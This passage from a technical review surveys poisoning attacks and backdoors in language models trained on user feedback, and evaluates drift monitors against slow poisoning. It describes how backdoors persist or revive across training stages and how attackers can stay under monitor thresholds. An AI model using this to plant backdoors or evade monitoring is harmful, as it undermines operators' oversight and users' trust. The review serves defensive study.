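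DPO was much less vulnerable than KTO. With the same data, the false claim about wags appeared in 11% of DPO's two-option answers and 5% of its open-ended ones. The corresponding two-option figures for KTO are 51% and 65%. This makes it hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the results as comparable, or their conclusion that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. Using DPO doesn't rule the attack out, but the choice of method seems to matter a great deal.

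All of these tests also lacked the honest corrections that held back the averaging detector. The honest ratings came from a general collection that presumably never mentioned a wag, so close to 100% of the ratings on that topic came from the attacker. The results are therefore weak evidence about subjects that many honest users ask about.

### Counting examples instead of percentages

A much larger set of experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and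 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

The pattern held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest data set and less than 0.1% of the largest. They found similar results when they taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

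This differs from the averaging detector, where the attacker's share set a firm limit because every honest point pulled on the same centre. A language model can learn a separate response to a rare trigger phrase. Honest data doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. A commercial system's large volume of data is therefore weak protection against a backdoor, and perhaps against any change on a topic that honest users rarely touch.

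Slow poisoning didn't put the attacker at much of a disadvantage either. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and the attack needed about the same number of them each time. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total needed, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When they fine-tuned Llama, poisoned examples spread evenly through the data also worked better than the same number bunched at the beginning or the end.

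The learning rate mattered, as it did for simpler learners. Poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as large. An operator who trains on telemetry at a lower learning rate forces the attacker to supply more poisoned examples, but the model also learns more slowly from honest users.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker writes 250 whole training examples, including the model's side of the conversation, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many false ratings an attacker needs. Users can write whole examples in a few systems, such as the database tool described earlier, where the user's final query becomes the correct answer, but not in systems where they can only click on a thumb. The experiments also covered only short gaps between poisoned batches, of four clean batches or fewer. An attacker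 who slipped one example into each of Cursor's five-hour cycles would reach 250 in 52 days, but the examples add up only if the early ones still affect the model when the last arrive.

### Poisoning at more than one stage

After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Preference training uses either Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the language model's answers.

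In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor across these stages to make models comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. They used four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data, or about 90 examples, made the backdoor work over 90% of the time. Clean preference training with either method then reduced this to almost zero.

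The backdoor had not gone away, though. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone gave 0% after clean DPO. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO data together gave 100%, and reached a high rate faster. These percentages are of different data sets, so the two 1.5% totals aren't equal numbers of examples. With PPO, the combination mattered even more. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted.

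Defenders of a model that updates continually can measure an attack success rate of zero after the attacker has already made progress. The planted behaviour no longer appears, but less poison is needed to bring it back. The gap between poisoning attempts may also matter. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO stages, the backdoor from fine-tuning could no longer be revived, though a backdoor introduced during DPO did last into the PPO stage.

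This experiment covers at most three training stages, each using a different method, whereas an update cycle repeats the same method on new data. The attacker in the experiment also has more access than most users do. Anyone a service asks to compare two answers can flip a preference, but they usually can't rewrite the service's examples of refusals.

Models that guard other systems can also learn from contaminated data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data can seriously corrupt safety classifiers that operators keep updating from newly observed attacks.

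*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) studies language models that sort security alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen added 100 mislabelled alerts about one user to a set of 1,000 correct ones. After a single round of fine-tuning, a Llama model and a Qwen model both dismissed every malicious alert about that user. But the Qwen model already dismissed 71% of those alerts after training on clean data, and the Llama model 20%, so the poisoning accounts for only part of the result. The poisoned Llama model's general accuracy was also only 82.7%, compared with 96% for the clean version, so comparing the two would have exposed the attack.

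### Whether honest training removes the planted behaviour

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "persistence" to mean how well an attack survives new conditions, including further training on clean data. Persistence is probably the most important property to measure for slow-drift poisoning. Hillel and colleagues tested their models straight after training, so their results don't show whether another week of honest ratings would have erased the false claims.

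Two studies from October 2026 tracked backdoors through later, unpoisoned training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* covers coding agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covers behaviour planted during a model's initial training on text. Their results differ sharply from some earlier results.

| Study | Where the backdoor entered | Honest training afterwards | What was left |
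|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Fine-tuning | 100,000 ordinary examples | Close to 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | 100 examples that contradict the backdoor | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Resumed pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps on ordinary text | A slowly falling rate |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Preference training on harmlessness | Close to 0%, but easier to revive |
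| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | 5,000 honest coding sessions, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 40–49%, then 44–55% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, at a 0.1% rate | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Most of it, at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters |

Honest data appears to work best when it directly contradicts the planted behaviour. In one test, a hundred examples of answering German questions in English achieved much of the effect that took up to 100,000 ordinary examples in another, though the models and backdoors differed. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data dealt with harmful requests, which is where their backdoor operated. When a backdoor enters training may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated Pythia's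 backdoor with a small amount of contradicting data.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor even without any new poison. In one setting of the coding-agent study, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 51% to 70%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so chance probably doesn't explain that rise, but it could easily explain the rise from 41% to 44% in another setting. A version of the backdoor designed to persist still worked 74% to 81% of the time at the end of training.

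Honest users object only to errors they notice, as the earlier example of busy developers showed. Their feedback would tend to correct an obviously false statement, but code without a security check still works, so the same feedback could reinforce the insecure habit that Hillel and colleagues planted.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of slow-drift poisoning would retrain a language model over many update cycles, with fresh honest feedback in each and an attacker who controls only a small share of the ratings. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to do this.

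The threat is well known. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could elicit biased answers, reward them with a thumbs-up and gradually shift a model without breaking into anything. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a coordinated campaign that uses repeated cycles of feedback to make a model give the wrong year for the founding of the United States, but calls its discussion theoretical. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which presents a system that trains continuously on live conversations, lists poisoning by hostile feedback among its risks and calls for stronger filtering. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses attacks on DPO mathematically, but for a fixed set of preferences collected in advance.

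Some experiments in federated learning, where participants send updates to a shared model, do run for many rounds. *BackFed* (2025) reports one in which attackers controlled 10% of the participants for 200 rounds, followed by 200 honest rounds. In two small text models, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time both during the attack and after it. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) extends this kind of test to fine-tuning larger language models. It reports that poisoning 2% of the data could start an attack and that poisoning 10% gave a success rate of over 85%.

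These are the closest matches in number of rounds, but the attacker in *BackFed* trains a poisoned model and submits the result, which is far more powerful than submitting ratings. Participants in federated learning also typically train on the same local data repeatedly, while users of a deployed product keep producing new data in response to the new model. The accumulative attack described earlier ran for 1,000 updates, but its attacker manipulated every one of them.

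*The Like Trap* (2026) is closer to the slow pace of a real campaign. Its attacker plants posts on a simulated social network in five stages, each preparing the audience for the next. Language-model agents play the users, and their "likes" determine what the recommender shows them. Posts from the final stage mostly appear after round 100 of about 200. The attack shifts which posts the agents see and like, so the experiment demonstrates gradual steering through feedback, but it doesn't show whether a retrained language model would shift in the same way.

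Research on attacks against agents that learn after deployment has mostly focused on targets outside the model's weights. According to *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), existing attacks mainly target an agent's stored memories or the lessons it draws from experience. The paper's own attack targets the agent's written skills.

Some older evidence comes from work on continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that ordinary backdoors faded as the model learned later tasks. The paper's own attack lasted longer because it used the parts of the network that change least during training. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tracked false facts across checkpoints of language models during continued pretraining on poisoned text. The models first gave fluent justifications for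 the false answers and only later became repetitive and incoherent, so poor writing is a late warning sign.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on persistence. Suppose that the attacker adds an amount *a* of the planted behaviour in each cycle, and that a fraction *ρ* of what was already there survives the cycle's honest training. After many cycles, the total approaches

*a*/(1 − *ρ*).

If 40% of the poisoning effect survives each cycle, roughly as in the coding-agent study, the total never exceeds 1.7 times a single cycle's effect, so the attacker gains very little by poisoning many cycles. If 99% survives, the total can reach 100 times a single cycle's effect. In *BackFed*, one model lost less than 1% of the backdoor's success over the last 50 honest rounds, or kept more than 99.98% per round. Success rates don't add up this way, since they stop at 100% and may jump suddenly. Still,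 the published persistence figures span almost the whole range from harmless to very dangerous.

It isn't clear whether single-run experiments exaggerate the risk or understate it. They leave out honest users who contradict the attacker, filters, and limits on how much each account can contribute, all of which would make an attack harder. But they also don't let the attacker adapt. Once a model starts to give the desired answer without special prompting, the attacker can reward it in ordinary conversations. The attack then no longer depends on the answer transferring from special prompts to ordinary conversations, which is where most attempts to plant invented facts failed.

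A proper test would also need a second copy of the model that learns only from honest feedback. Without it, an experimenter could easily blame an attacker for a change that honest users had caused. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) found that personal agents which learned from ordinary, unpoisoned user feedback became more likely to obey instructions that a third party had hidden in the material they were reading. The agents had learned to complete tasks on request, and this carried over to requests that did not come from the user.

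## Monitoring the distribution of incoming data

The operator's first chance to catch planted data is before the model trains on it. A drift monitor compares new telemetry with older telemetry and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Operators mostly use these monitors to find broken data pipelines and changes in customers' behaviour, but they might also detect a poisoning campaign.

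Setting up a monitor means choosing what to measure, what to compare it with, which statistical test to use, and how large a difference should raise an alarm. The choice of comparison matters most against slow-drift poisoning.

### What to measure

The operator can measure the model's inputs, the labels or rewards, the model's outputs, or its errors. Inputs are available immediately, but an attacker may not need to change them. When spammers report spam as "not spam", the messages can look the same as before, with only their labels changed.

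Errors are the most direct measure, but counting them requires correct answers (labels), which often arrive late. *What Changed?* (2026) measured how much this slows detection. A monitor detected a change in the relation between inputs and answers after 1,300 examples when labels arrived promptly, 2,300 when they came 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. The delay did not affect alarms about the inputs.

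Telemetry creates a worse problem when users' reactions serve as the correct answers, because an attacker who submits reactions also influences the measured error rate. As the model learns to recommend what the attacker's accounts approve of, those accounts report fewer mistakes, so the measured error can fall while the model gets worse.

A test that checks one feature at a time also ignores changes in how features are correlated, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) points out. Suppose developers react equally often to suggestions of two software libraries and accept half of each. If an attacker raises acceptance of one library to 60% and lowers the other to 40%, the overall acceptance rate stays at 50%. Only a test that checks library and reaction together will detect the change.

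### Two-sample tests and cumulative tests

A two-sample test estimates whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number, such as the length of a request. Let *F*ref(*x*) be the fraction of reference values that are no greater than *x*, and *F*new(*x*) the same fraction for the new batch. The test takes the largest gap between the two:

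*D* = max over *x* of |*F*new(*x*) − *F*ref(*x*)|.

With 10,000 values in each batch, chance alone pushes *D* above 0.019 in 5% of comparisons and above 0.023 in 1%.

The formula implies that attackers are harder to detect when they control only a small share of the data. If planted values make up a fraction *v* of the new batch, they can shift its distribution by at most *v* on this measure, however extreme they are, because the rest of the batch still follows the old distribution. An attacker who controls 1% of 10,000 events therefore can't push the underlying gap above 0.01, which is well below either threshold.

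Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, including the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. It needs a function *k* that scores how similar two examples are. If *x* and *x*′ stand for reference examples and *y* and *y*′ for new ones,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

The result is near zero when examples from different batches resemble each other as much as examples from the same batch do. To set a threshold, the operator can pool the two batches, randomly split the pool in two many times, and record how large the result gets by chance.

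These tests judge each comparison separately, whereas a cumulative test adds up evidence over time. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". In the form given by *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), it keeps a running score

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *b*),

where *z*ₜ is the latest measurement of how far the data departs from normal, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary variation. When the score passes a threshold *τ*, the test raises an alarm and resets the score to zero. A long run of small excesses can therefore raise an alarm even if none of them would do so alone. The Page–Hinkley test is similar, but compares each new value with an average of earlier ones.

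An attacker can still use the allowance by keeping *z* just below *b*, so that the score never builds up, however long the attack lasts. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), which deals with industrial control systems, therefore judges detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. That is a better standard for slow poisoning than the detection rate for attacks not designed to evade detection.

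### Comparing with yesterday or with a fixed day

Suppose a metric has a standard deviation of 1 and is measured on 10,000 events a day, and an attacker adds 0.002 to its average every day. The daily average has a standard error of 0.01, which is the typical size of its random error, and the difference between two daily averages has a standard error of 0.014.

A rolling reference moves forward with each cycle, so the monitor always compares today's data with yesterday's. The attacker's contribution to that difference is 0.002, or 0.14 standard errors. After a year, the daily contribution is still 0.14 standard errors, but the metric has moved by a total of 0.73.

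With a fixed reference, the monitor compares every day with the same clean day from before the attack. After 30 days the difference is 0.06, or 4.2 standard errors, which would occur by chance only about once in 45,000 comparisons. The KS test gives a similar result. If the metric is normally distributed, the underlying gap *D* is 0.0008 against yesterday but 0.024 against the fixed day, just above the 1% threshold.

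This calculation assumes that honest users behave identically every day. If holidays, product launches and other ordinary events also move the daily average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of a difference between two days rises to 0.072. Thirty days of poisoning then shift the average by only 0.8 standard errors. Collecting more telemetry events barely helps, because most of the variation comes from user behavior rather than sampling. This variation sets a noise floor, below which the comparison can't distinguish an attack from ordinary change. The attacker would need about 153 days to shift the average by 4.2 standard errors.

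The table gives the size of the attack on day 30, in standard errors, for four choices of reference.

| Reference | Sampling noise only | With honest daily variation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| One clean day | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of 30 clean days | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Average of all 30 days since the start, including poisoned ones | 3.0 | 0.6 |

A growing reference does worse than a clean one of the same length because it absorbs part of the attack. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also objects to growing references, because data from after a change enters the comparison and makes later data look less unusual.

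Accumulating evidence over many days helps much more than lengthening the reference. Suppose the operator runs a CUSUM on the daily averages, measured in standard errors from a long clean reference, with allowance *b* = 0.5 and threshold *τ* = 5. If honest days vary independently, this gives a false alarm about once every 940 days. It would typically detect the attack after about ten days with sampling noise alone, and after about four weeks with the honest variation included. If the reference is the previous day instead, the daily excess of 0.14 is below the allowance, so the evidence never accumulates.

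Daily averages are often not independent, even without an attack. A change in users' habits tends to persist, so the average drifts instead of returning to its old level. If it moves by a random step of about 0.05 each day, it will typically have drifted 0.27 after 30 days, more than four times the attacker's 0.06. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to time and the random drift only with the square root of time, so the attack would eventually stand out, but it would take about 15 years to reach three standard deviations. Most metrics probably fall somewhere between fully independent days and this random walk. An operator can find out where by checking how far old, trusted telemetry drifted over a month.

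Window size involves a similar compromise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows detect sudden changes well but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. An operator worried about slow poisoning needs long windows even if shorter ones already catch broken pipelines.

Commercial monitoring tools offer both kinds of reference. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* defines "skew" as a difference between production data and the data that trained the model. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* uses "drift" for change in production over time. Customers can monitor both. The training data is a fixed reference only if the operator doesn't change it. If the model retrains on telemetry every cycle and the operator updates the reference to match, it becomes a rolling reference.

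*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) likewise applies one test both ways. It compares neighbouring windows in one data set and uses a static reference in another, from e-commerce. It notes that the static version takes much less computation.

*Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that has to withstand deliberate attack and uses both a fixed and a moving reference. It checks equipment for quantum key distribution, a method of exchanging encryption keys. The fixed-reference tests compare recent measurements with those from when the equipment was set up. Slow drift that no attack caused builds up in these comparisons, so the alarm thresholds have to be higher, which makes the tests less sensitive. The monitor therefore also compares recent measurements with the 48 measurement windows just before them. *Q-TRACE* acknowledges that an attack that grows slowly enough can evade these added tests, and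 relies on the fixed reference to catch it eventually.

An operator can't keep one reference forever, though, because after a year of legitimate drift almost all incoming data differs from it and the alarm never stops. But replacing the reference incorporates any undetected poisoning into the new one. In the example, an operator who adopts a new reference every 30 days gives the attacker another 0.06 each time. Someone therefore needs to check the new reference without relying on the monitor, for instance by reviewing a sample by hand.

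### False alarms

An operator who tests 200 features once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, will get an average of two false alarms a day. If the features vary independently, only about one day in seven passes without any. Testing every five hours, as often as Cursor updates Composer, would produce nearly ten a day. Engineers who get this many false alarms are likely to ignore a real one.

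The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 1%, each of the 200 tests is allowed a rate of 0.005%, which raises the threshold from about 2.6 to 4.1 standard errors. In the earlier example with sampling noise alone, comparison against a fixed reference then detects the drift on day 29 instead of day 19.

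*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms in simulated 30-day monitoring runs, using census records with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same distribution as a fixed reference, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), the measure in the study that is most common in industry, did by far the worst. It sorts values into bins and compares the fraction in each bin with the reference. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 1.6 days on average with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Small batches cause false alarms because, with ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives a PSI of roughly 0.18, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

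The KS test raised false alarms on no more than 0.4 of the 30 days at any batch size. MMD did equally well, but it missed all the drift that Singh then added to the age feature, even a shift of 20 years. The KS test detected that shift on 90% of the drift days, and a shift of five years on 30%. A monitor that never raises a false alarm may be insensitive, so operators should test it with artificial changes of the size they need to detect. Slow poisoning would produce much smaller shifts than any in this study.

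Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Without a correction, testing 14 features at the usual 5% level should have produced alarms on about half of all days, far more than the study found. The software may already have been correcting for multiple features. The PSI results don't depend on this, but the study is poor evidence about the effect of the correction.

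Testing every day also increases the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for the number of features doesn't account for this. Newer methods account for repeated testing by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Winnings grow when the data contradicts that assumption, and the monitor raises an alarm when they become large. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long monitoring continues. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) instead controls the average time until a false alarm.

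That method also learns which kind of change to look for as data arrives. This could be useful for telemetry, because an operator rarely knows in advance what an attacker will change. The method detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed target in three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes medical notes. In those experiments, about 30 reference examples were enough to control false alarms. But these guarantees cover only false alarms caused by chance, not alarms caused by legitimate drift, which is a real change that the monitor is supposed to detect.

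Standard detectors can also raise too few alarms. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) used three classical detectors, including Page–Hinkley, to trigger updates to a model that forecasts computing demand. Even under gradual drift, the results were no better than never updating, and updating on a fixed schedule worked better. The number of alarms is also an unreliable measure of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) found that this number varied greatly with the classifier, the type of attack and the amount of poisoned data.

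### Changes that a choice of windows will always miss

More data reduces sampling noise, but monitors miss some changes even with unlimited data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer worked out exactly which changes a monitor misses when it compares the average distributions in two windows of time. Such a monitor misses any change that leaves those averages equal in every pair of windows it compares. This holds for any measure of difference, so switching from the KS test to MMD, for example, doesn't help.

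The theorem gives a different set of missed changes for each way of choosing windows:

| Windows compared | Changes missed with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring windows of the same length, both moving forward | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
| A fixed initial window and a moving one | The same patterns, if their average matches the initial window |
| Everything so far and a moving window | Changes within the initial period, if the data then stays constant at that period's average |

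For instance, a monitor that compares each week with the previous week can't detect data that changes from day to day in the same way every week. Hinder and colleagues confirmed the predictions, with one exception, on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, using 500 runs for each case. On a repeating pattern, a monitor with two moving windows typically found only differences that chance would produce about 30% of the time. A monitor whose reference data kept growing detected the pattern clearly.

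A steady upward trend isn't a repeating pattern, so with unlimited data all three designs would detect it. A slow attacker evades detection by a rolling reference only because the change per cycle is smaller than the noise. The theorem therefore describes a separate method, in which the attacker could hide activity behind a regular schedule.

Combining monitors leaves fewer undetectable changes because an attacker has to evade all of the monitors at once. A change that evades both seven-day and five-day moving windows has to repeat every seven days and every five days, which is possible only if it repeats every day. Adding a monitor with a growing reference rules out these daily patterns too, because it misses only data that stays constant after the initial period, and a daily pattern that does so never changes. With unlimited data, no change can therefore evade all three monitors, provided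 that the moving windows also cover the initial period. However, combining monitors causes more false alarms or requires a stricter threshold for each test.

Choosing a suitable window length can keep a detector from flagging routine cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, while with one-week windows it mostly ignored them and flagged the leak. An operator of a workplace tool could also use weekly windows to avoid flagging weekends, but this would help an attacker who is active only at weekends, provided the activity started gradually.

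### Attacks on rare topics

Attacks on a small part of the data are also hard to detect in overall statistics. In the earlier example of an obscure software library, the attacker supplied 100 of a million reactions, which can shift the overall distribution by at most 0.0001 on the KS measure. The operator would need about 370 million events in each batch for the 5% threshold to fall that low.

Monitoring the library separately makes a crude attack obvious. If 20% of 200 honest reactions are acceptances and the attacker adds 100 reactions that are all acceptances, the acceptance rate rises to 47%, more than 11 standard errors above its old level. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 separate topics, the detection threshold is only about 4.9 standard errors.

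But a careful attacker doesn't need 47%. Under Tab's simplified reward, the model starts to show a suggestion when acceptance passes 25%, and 14 false acceptances among 214 reactions are enough to get it there. That rise is 1.9 standard errors, well below the alarm threshold. If the honest rate stays constant, pooling seven cycles of data against a fixed reference would bring it to about 5.1, but the model would already have trained on those seven cycles.

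*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of targeted monitoring on a filter for abusive comments. A general measure of how much the text had changed between earlier and later comments reached 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But the proportion of comments that attacked people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and toxic comments that the filter missed rose by 1.2 points. Both increases exceeded their thresholds of 0.5 points.

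In a second test on deliberately difficult hate speech, the general measure reached 0.28 and again raised no alarm, although missed toxic comments rose by 13 points. A threshold of 0.25 would have raised an alarm, so the first test is better evidence that an overall measure can miss a harmful change. The most useful monitor counts missed toxic comments, but it relied on correct labels that an operator wouldn't have immediately.

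### How detectors perform under gradual change and attack

Experiments on gradual corruption suggest that detection can depend on a narrow range of drift rates. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied control programs for four simulated robots. A second model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and three kinds of detector checked for unusually large prediction errors. Hong added a gradually growing error to the velocity readings.

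As Hong increased the growth rate, the detection rate rose steeply from near zero to near 100% with every robot and every kind of detector. The growth rate at which this happened varied about tenfold with a single detector's settings, and it also differed between robots. Larger prediction models made smaller errors but barely changed this threshold. An operator therefore can't infer the smallest detectable attack from the model's accuracy and has to measure it on their own system.

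CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of the cases that had no drift, because the prediction errors were not stable over time. Honest behaviour that shifts over time causes the same problem in the earlier example. The most fragile simulated robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm.

Hong also reports that no detector could find errors that oscillated around zero. That result is less convincing because the oscillating errors kept the same peak size, while the growing ones could build up over 700 steps. At the same setting, a growing error could end up 700 times as large as the peak of an oscillating one.

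The control programs and prediction models in Hong's robots had finished training before the test, and only the sensor readings changed, so the detectors had a fixed standard of normal behaviour. If the models had kept training on the corrupted readings, that standard would have moved towards the corruption. The experiment therefore shows that slow change can escape a detector even in fairly favourable conditions, but it doesn't give a threshold for a system that learns from telemetry.

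*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests deliberate attacks on two malware drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE represents each program as a point in a space where malware and harmless software form separate clusters, and flags programs far from the centres of both. Transcendent checks how typical a program is of its predicted class and how poorly it fits the other. Each month in the experiments, analysts inspected the 500 programs that looked most unusual. The attacker had to make the classifier accept a malicious program and keep that program out of the 500.

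The attacker knew 10% of the training data and could add features to programs but not remove them. In the poisoning attack, the attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which entered the training data with correct labels. After retraining, malware with the same trigger fooled the classifier 87–100% of the time at the maximum allowed trigger strength.

Evading the drift detector as well was harder, and adding more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE relies on a network that must reconstruct each program from its compressed representation. As the number of poisoned programs grew, the network had to spread their representations out to distinguish them. This moved programs with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless cluster, so the malware looked more unusual. The same happened with a version of Transcendent built on this kind of network.

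Attackers who disguised malware without any poisoning could also change a program too much. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often, but they could produce combinations of features that CADE had never encountered. Transcendent was easier to evade when it used the ordinary malware classifier's internal representation, which doesn't force the two classes as far apart.

These failures show that a drift detector can stop an attack that would defeat the classifier without one. They are weaker evidence that it can stop slow poisoning, because only the attacks with too much poison or too large a change failed. Yang and colleagues also tested only one round of retraining, in which all the added data came from the attacker. A patient attacker would use smaller changes and check their effect after each update.

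### A detector designed to ignore poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) make the strongest claim that a monitor can separate attacks from real change, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They divide attacks into two types. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples, for instance by changing labels. In a concept-based attack, the planted examples form a coherent false pattern, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

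One drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. When the data changes, its reconstruction errors grow. The detector tracks the trend in these errors within each batch and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

Two additions are meant to stop poisoned examples from distorting this process. One limits how much unusual examples can change the network's weights. The other uses a model of noise to switch off inputs that appear to be noise. When Korycki and Krawczyk tested the additions separately, the limit helped more against instance-based attacks, and the noise model helped more against concept-based ones.

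They compared the detector with five established ones on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Six streams were artificial, and six came from real sources such as network intrusion records and physics experiments. For instance-based attacks, they randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples. For concept-based attacks, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. Every test used the same kind of decision tree as the classifier, and the drift detector signaled when the tree should adapt.

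The new detector did best on all 12 streams under both types of attack. Its robustness scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for instance-based attacks, compared with 0.49 to 0.87 for the best rival on each stream. For concept-based attacks, its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, compared with 0.26 to 0.74 for the best rivals. It also did best when only 5% to 30% of examples had labels.

The paper's formula defines the scores as the proportion of performance lost, which would make lower scores better, but the paper treats higher scores as better. The scores may instead be the proportion retained. Korycki and Krawczyk also report the decision tree's accuracy directly, and the new detector did much better under heavy attack by that measure too. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores.

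Neither type of attack was slow, however. Random label changes push the model in different directions, so they don't build up into a particular error. The artificial patterns were coherent, but each was a burst of 250 examples, and nothing made one burst continue where the previous one stopped. Even 100 bursts make up only 2.5% of the shortest stream. The experiments show that the detector resists noise and short bursts of false data, but they don't test whether it resists gradual poisoning.

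There is also a reason to expect the detector to miss a slow attack. It discounts examples that differ sharply from what it has learned, and it keeps learning from each new batch. A slow attacker's examples differ only slightly from recent data, so the detector would probably accept them and adjust what it treats as normal, much like the running-average detector that Kloft and Laskov studied.

Korycki and Krawczyk judged detectors by how accurate the classifier remained, without checking whether each alarm correctly identified a real change or an attack. A direct test would insert a false pattern that grows steadily over the whole stream, alongside a genuine change that grows at the same rate, and score the detector on telling them apart. Whether any monitor could pass this test depends on whether the data contains information that distinguishes the two.

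### Watching for harm instead of change

Risk monitoring avoids part of this problem by checking whether the model's mistakes have become more frequent or more serious. Changes in the inputs don't cause an alarm as long as the model still handles them well. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) points out that a successful model may change the world it operates in, so a shift in the data can be a sign that the system is working.

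The difficulty is that measuring mistakes takes correct answers from a source that the attacker can't influence, and these are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a few of them go further with the help of a second model. At each step, a small number of examples have trusted labels and a larger number don't. The second model supplies labels for all of them. In its simplest form, the estimate of the deployed model's loss, a score for how bad its mistakes are, is

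average loss on the unlabelled examples, using the second model's labels
+ average of (true loss − loss using the second model's labels) on the trusted examples.

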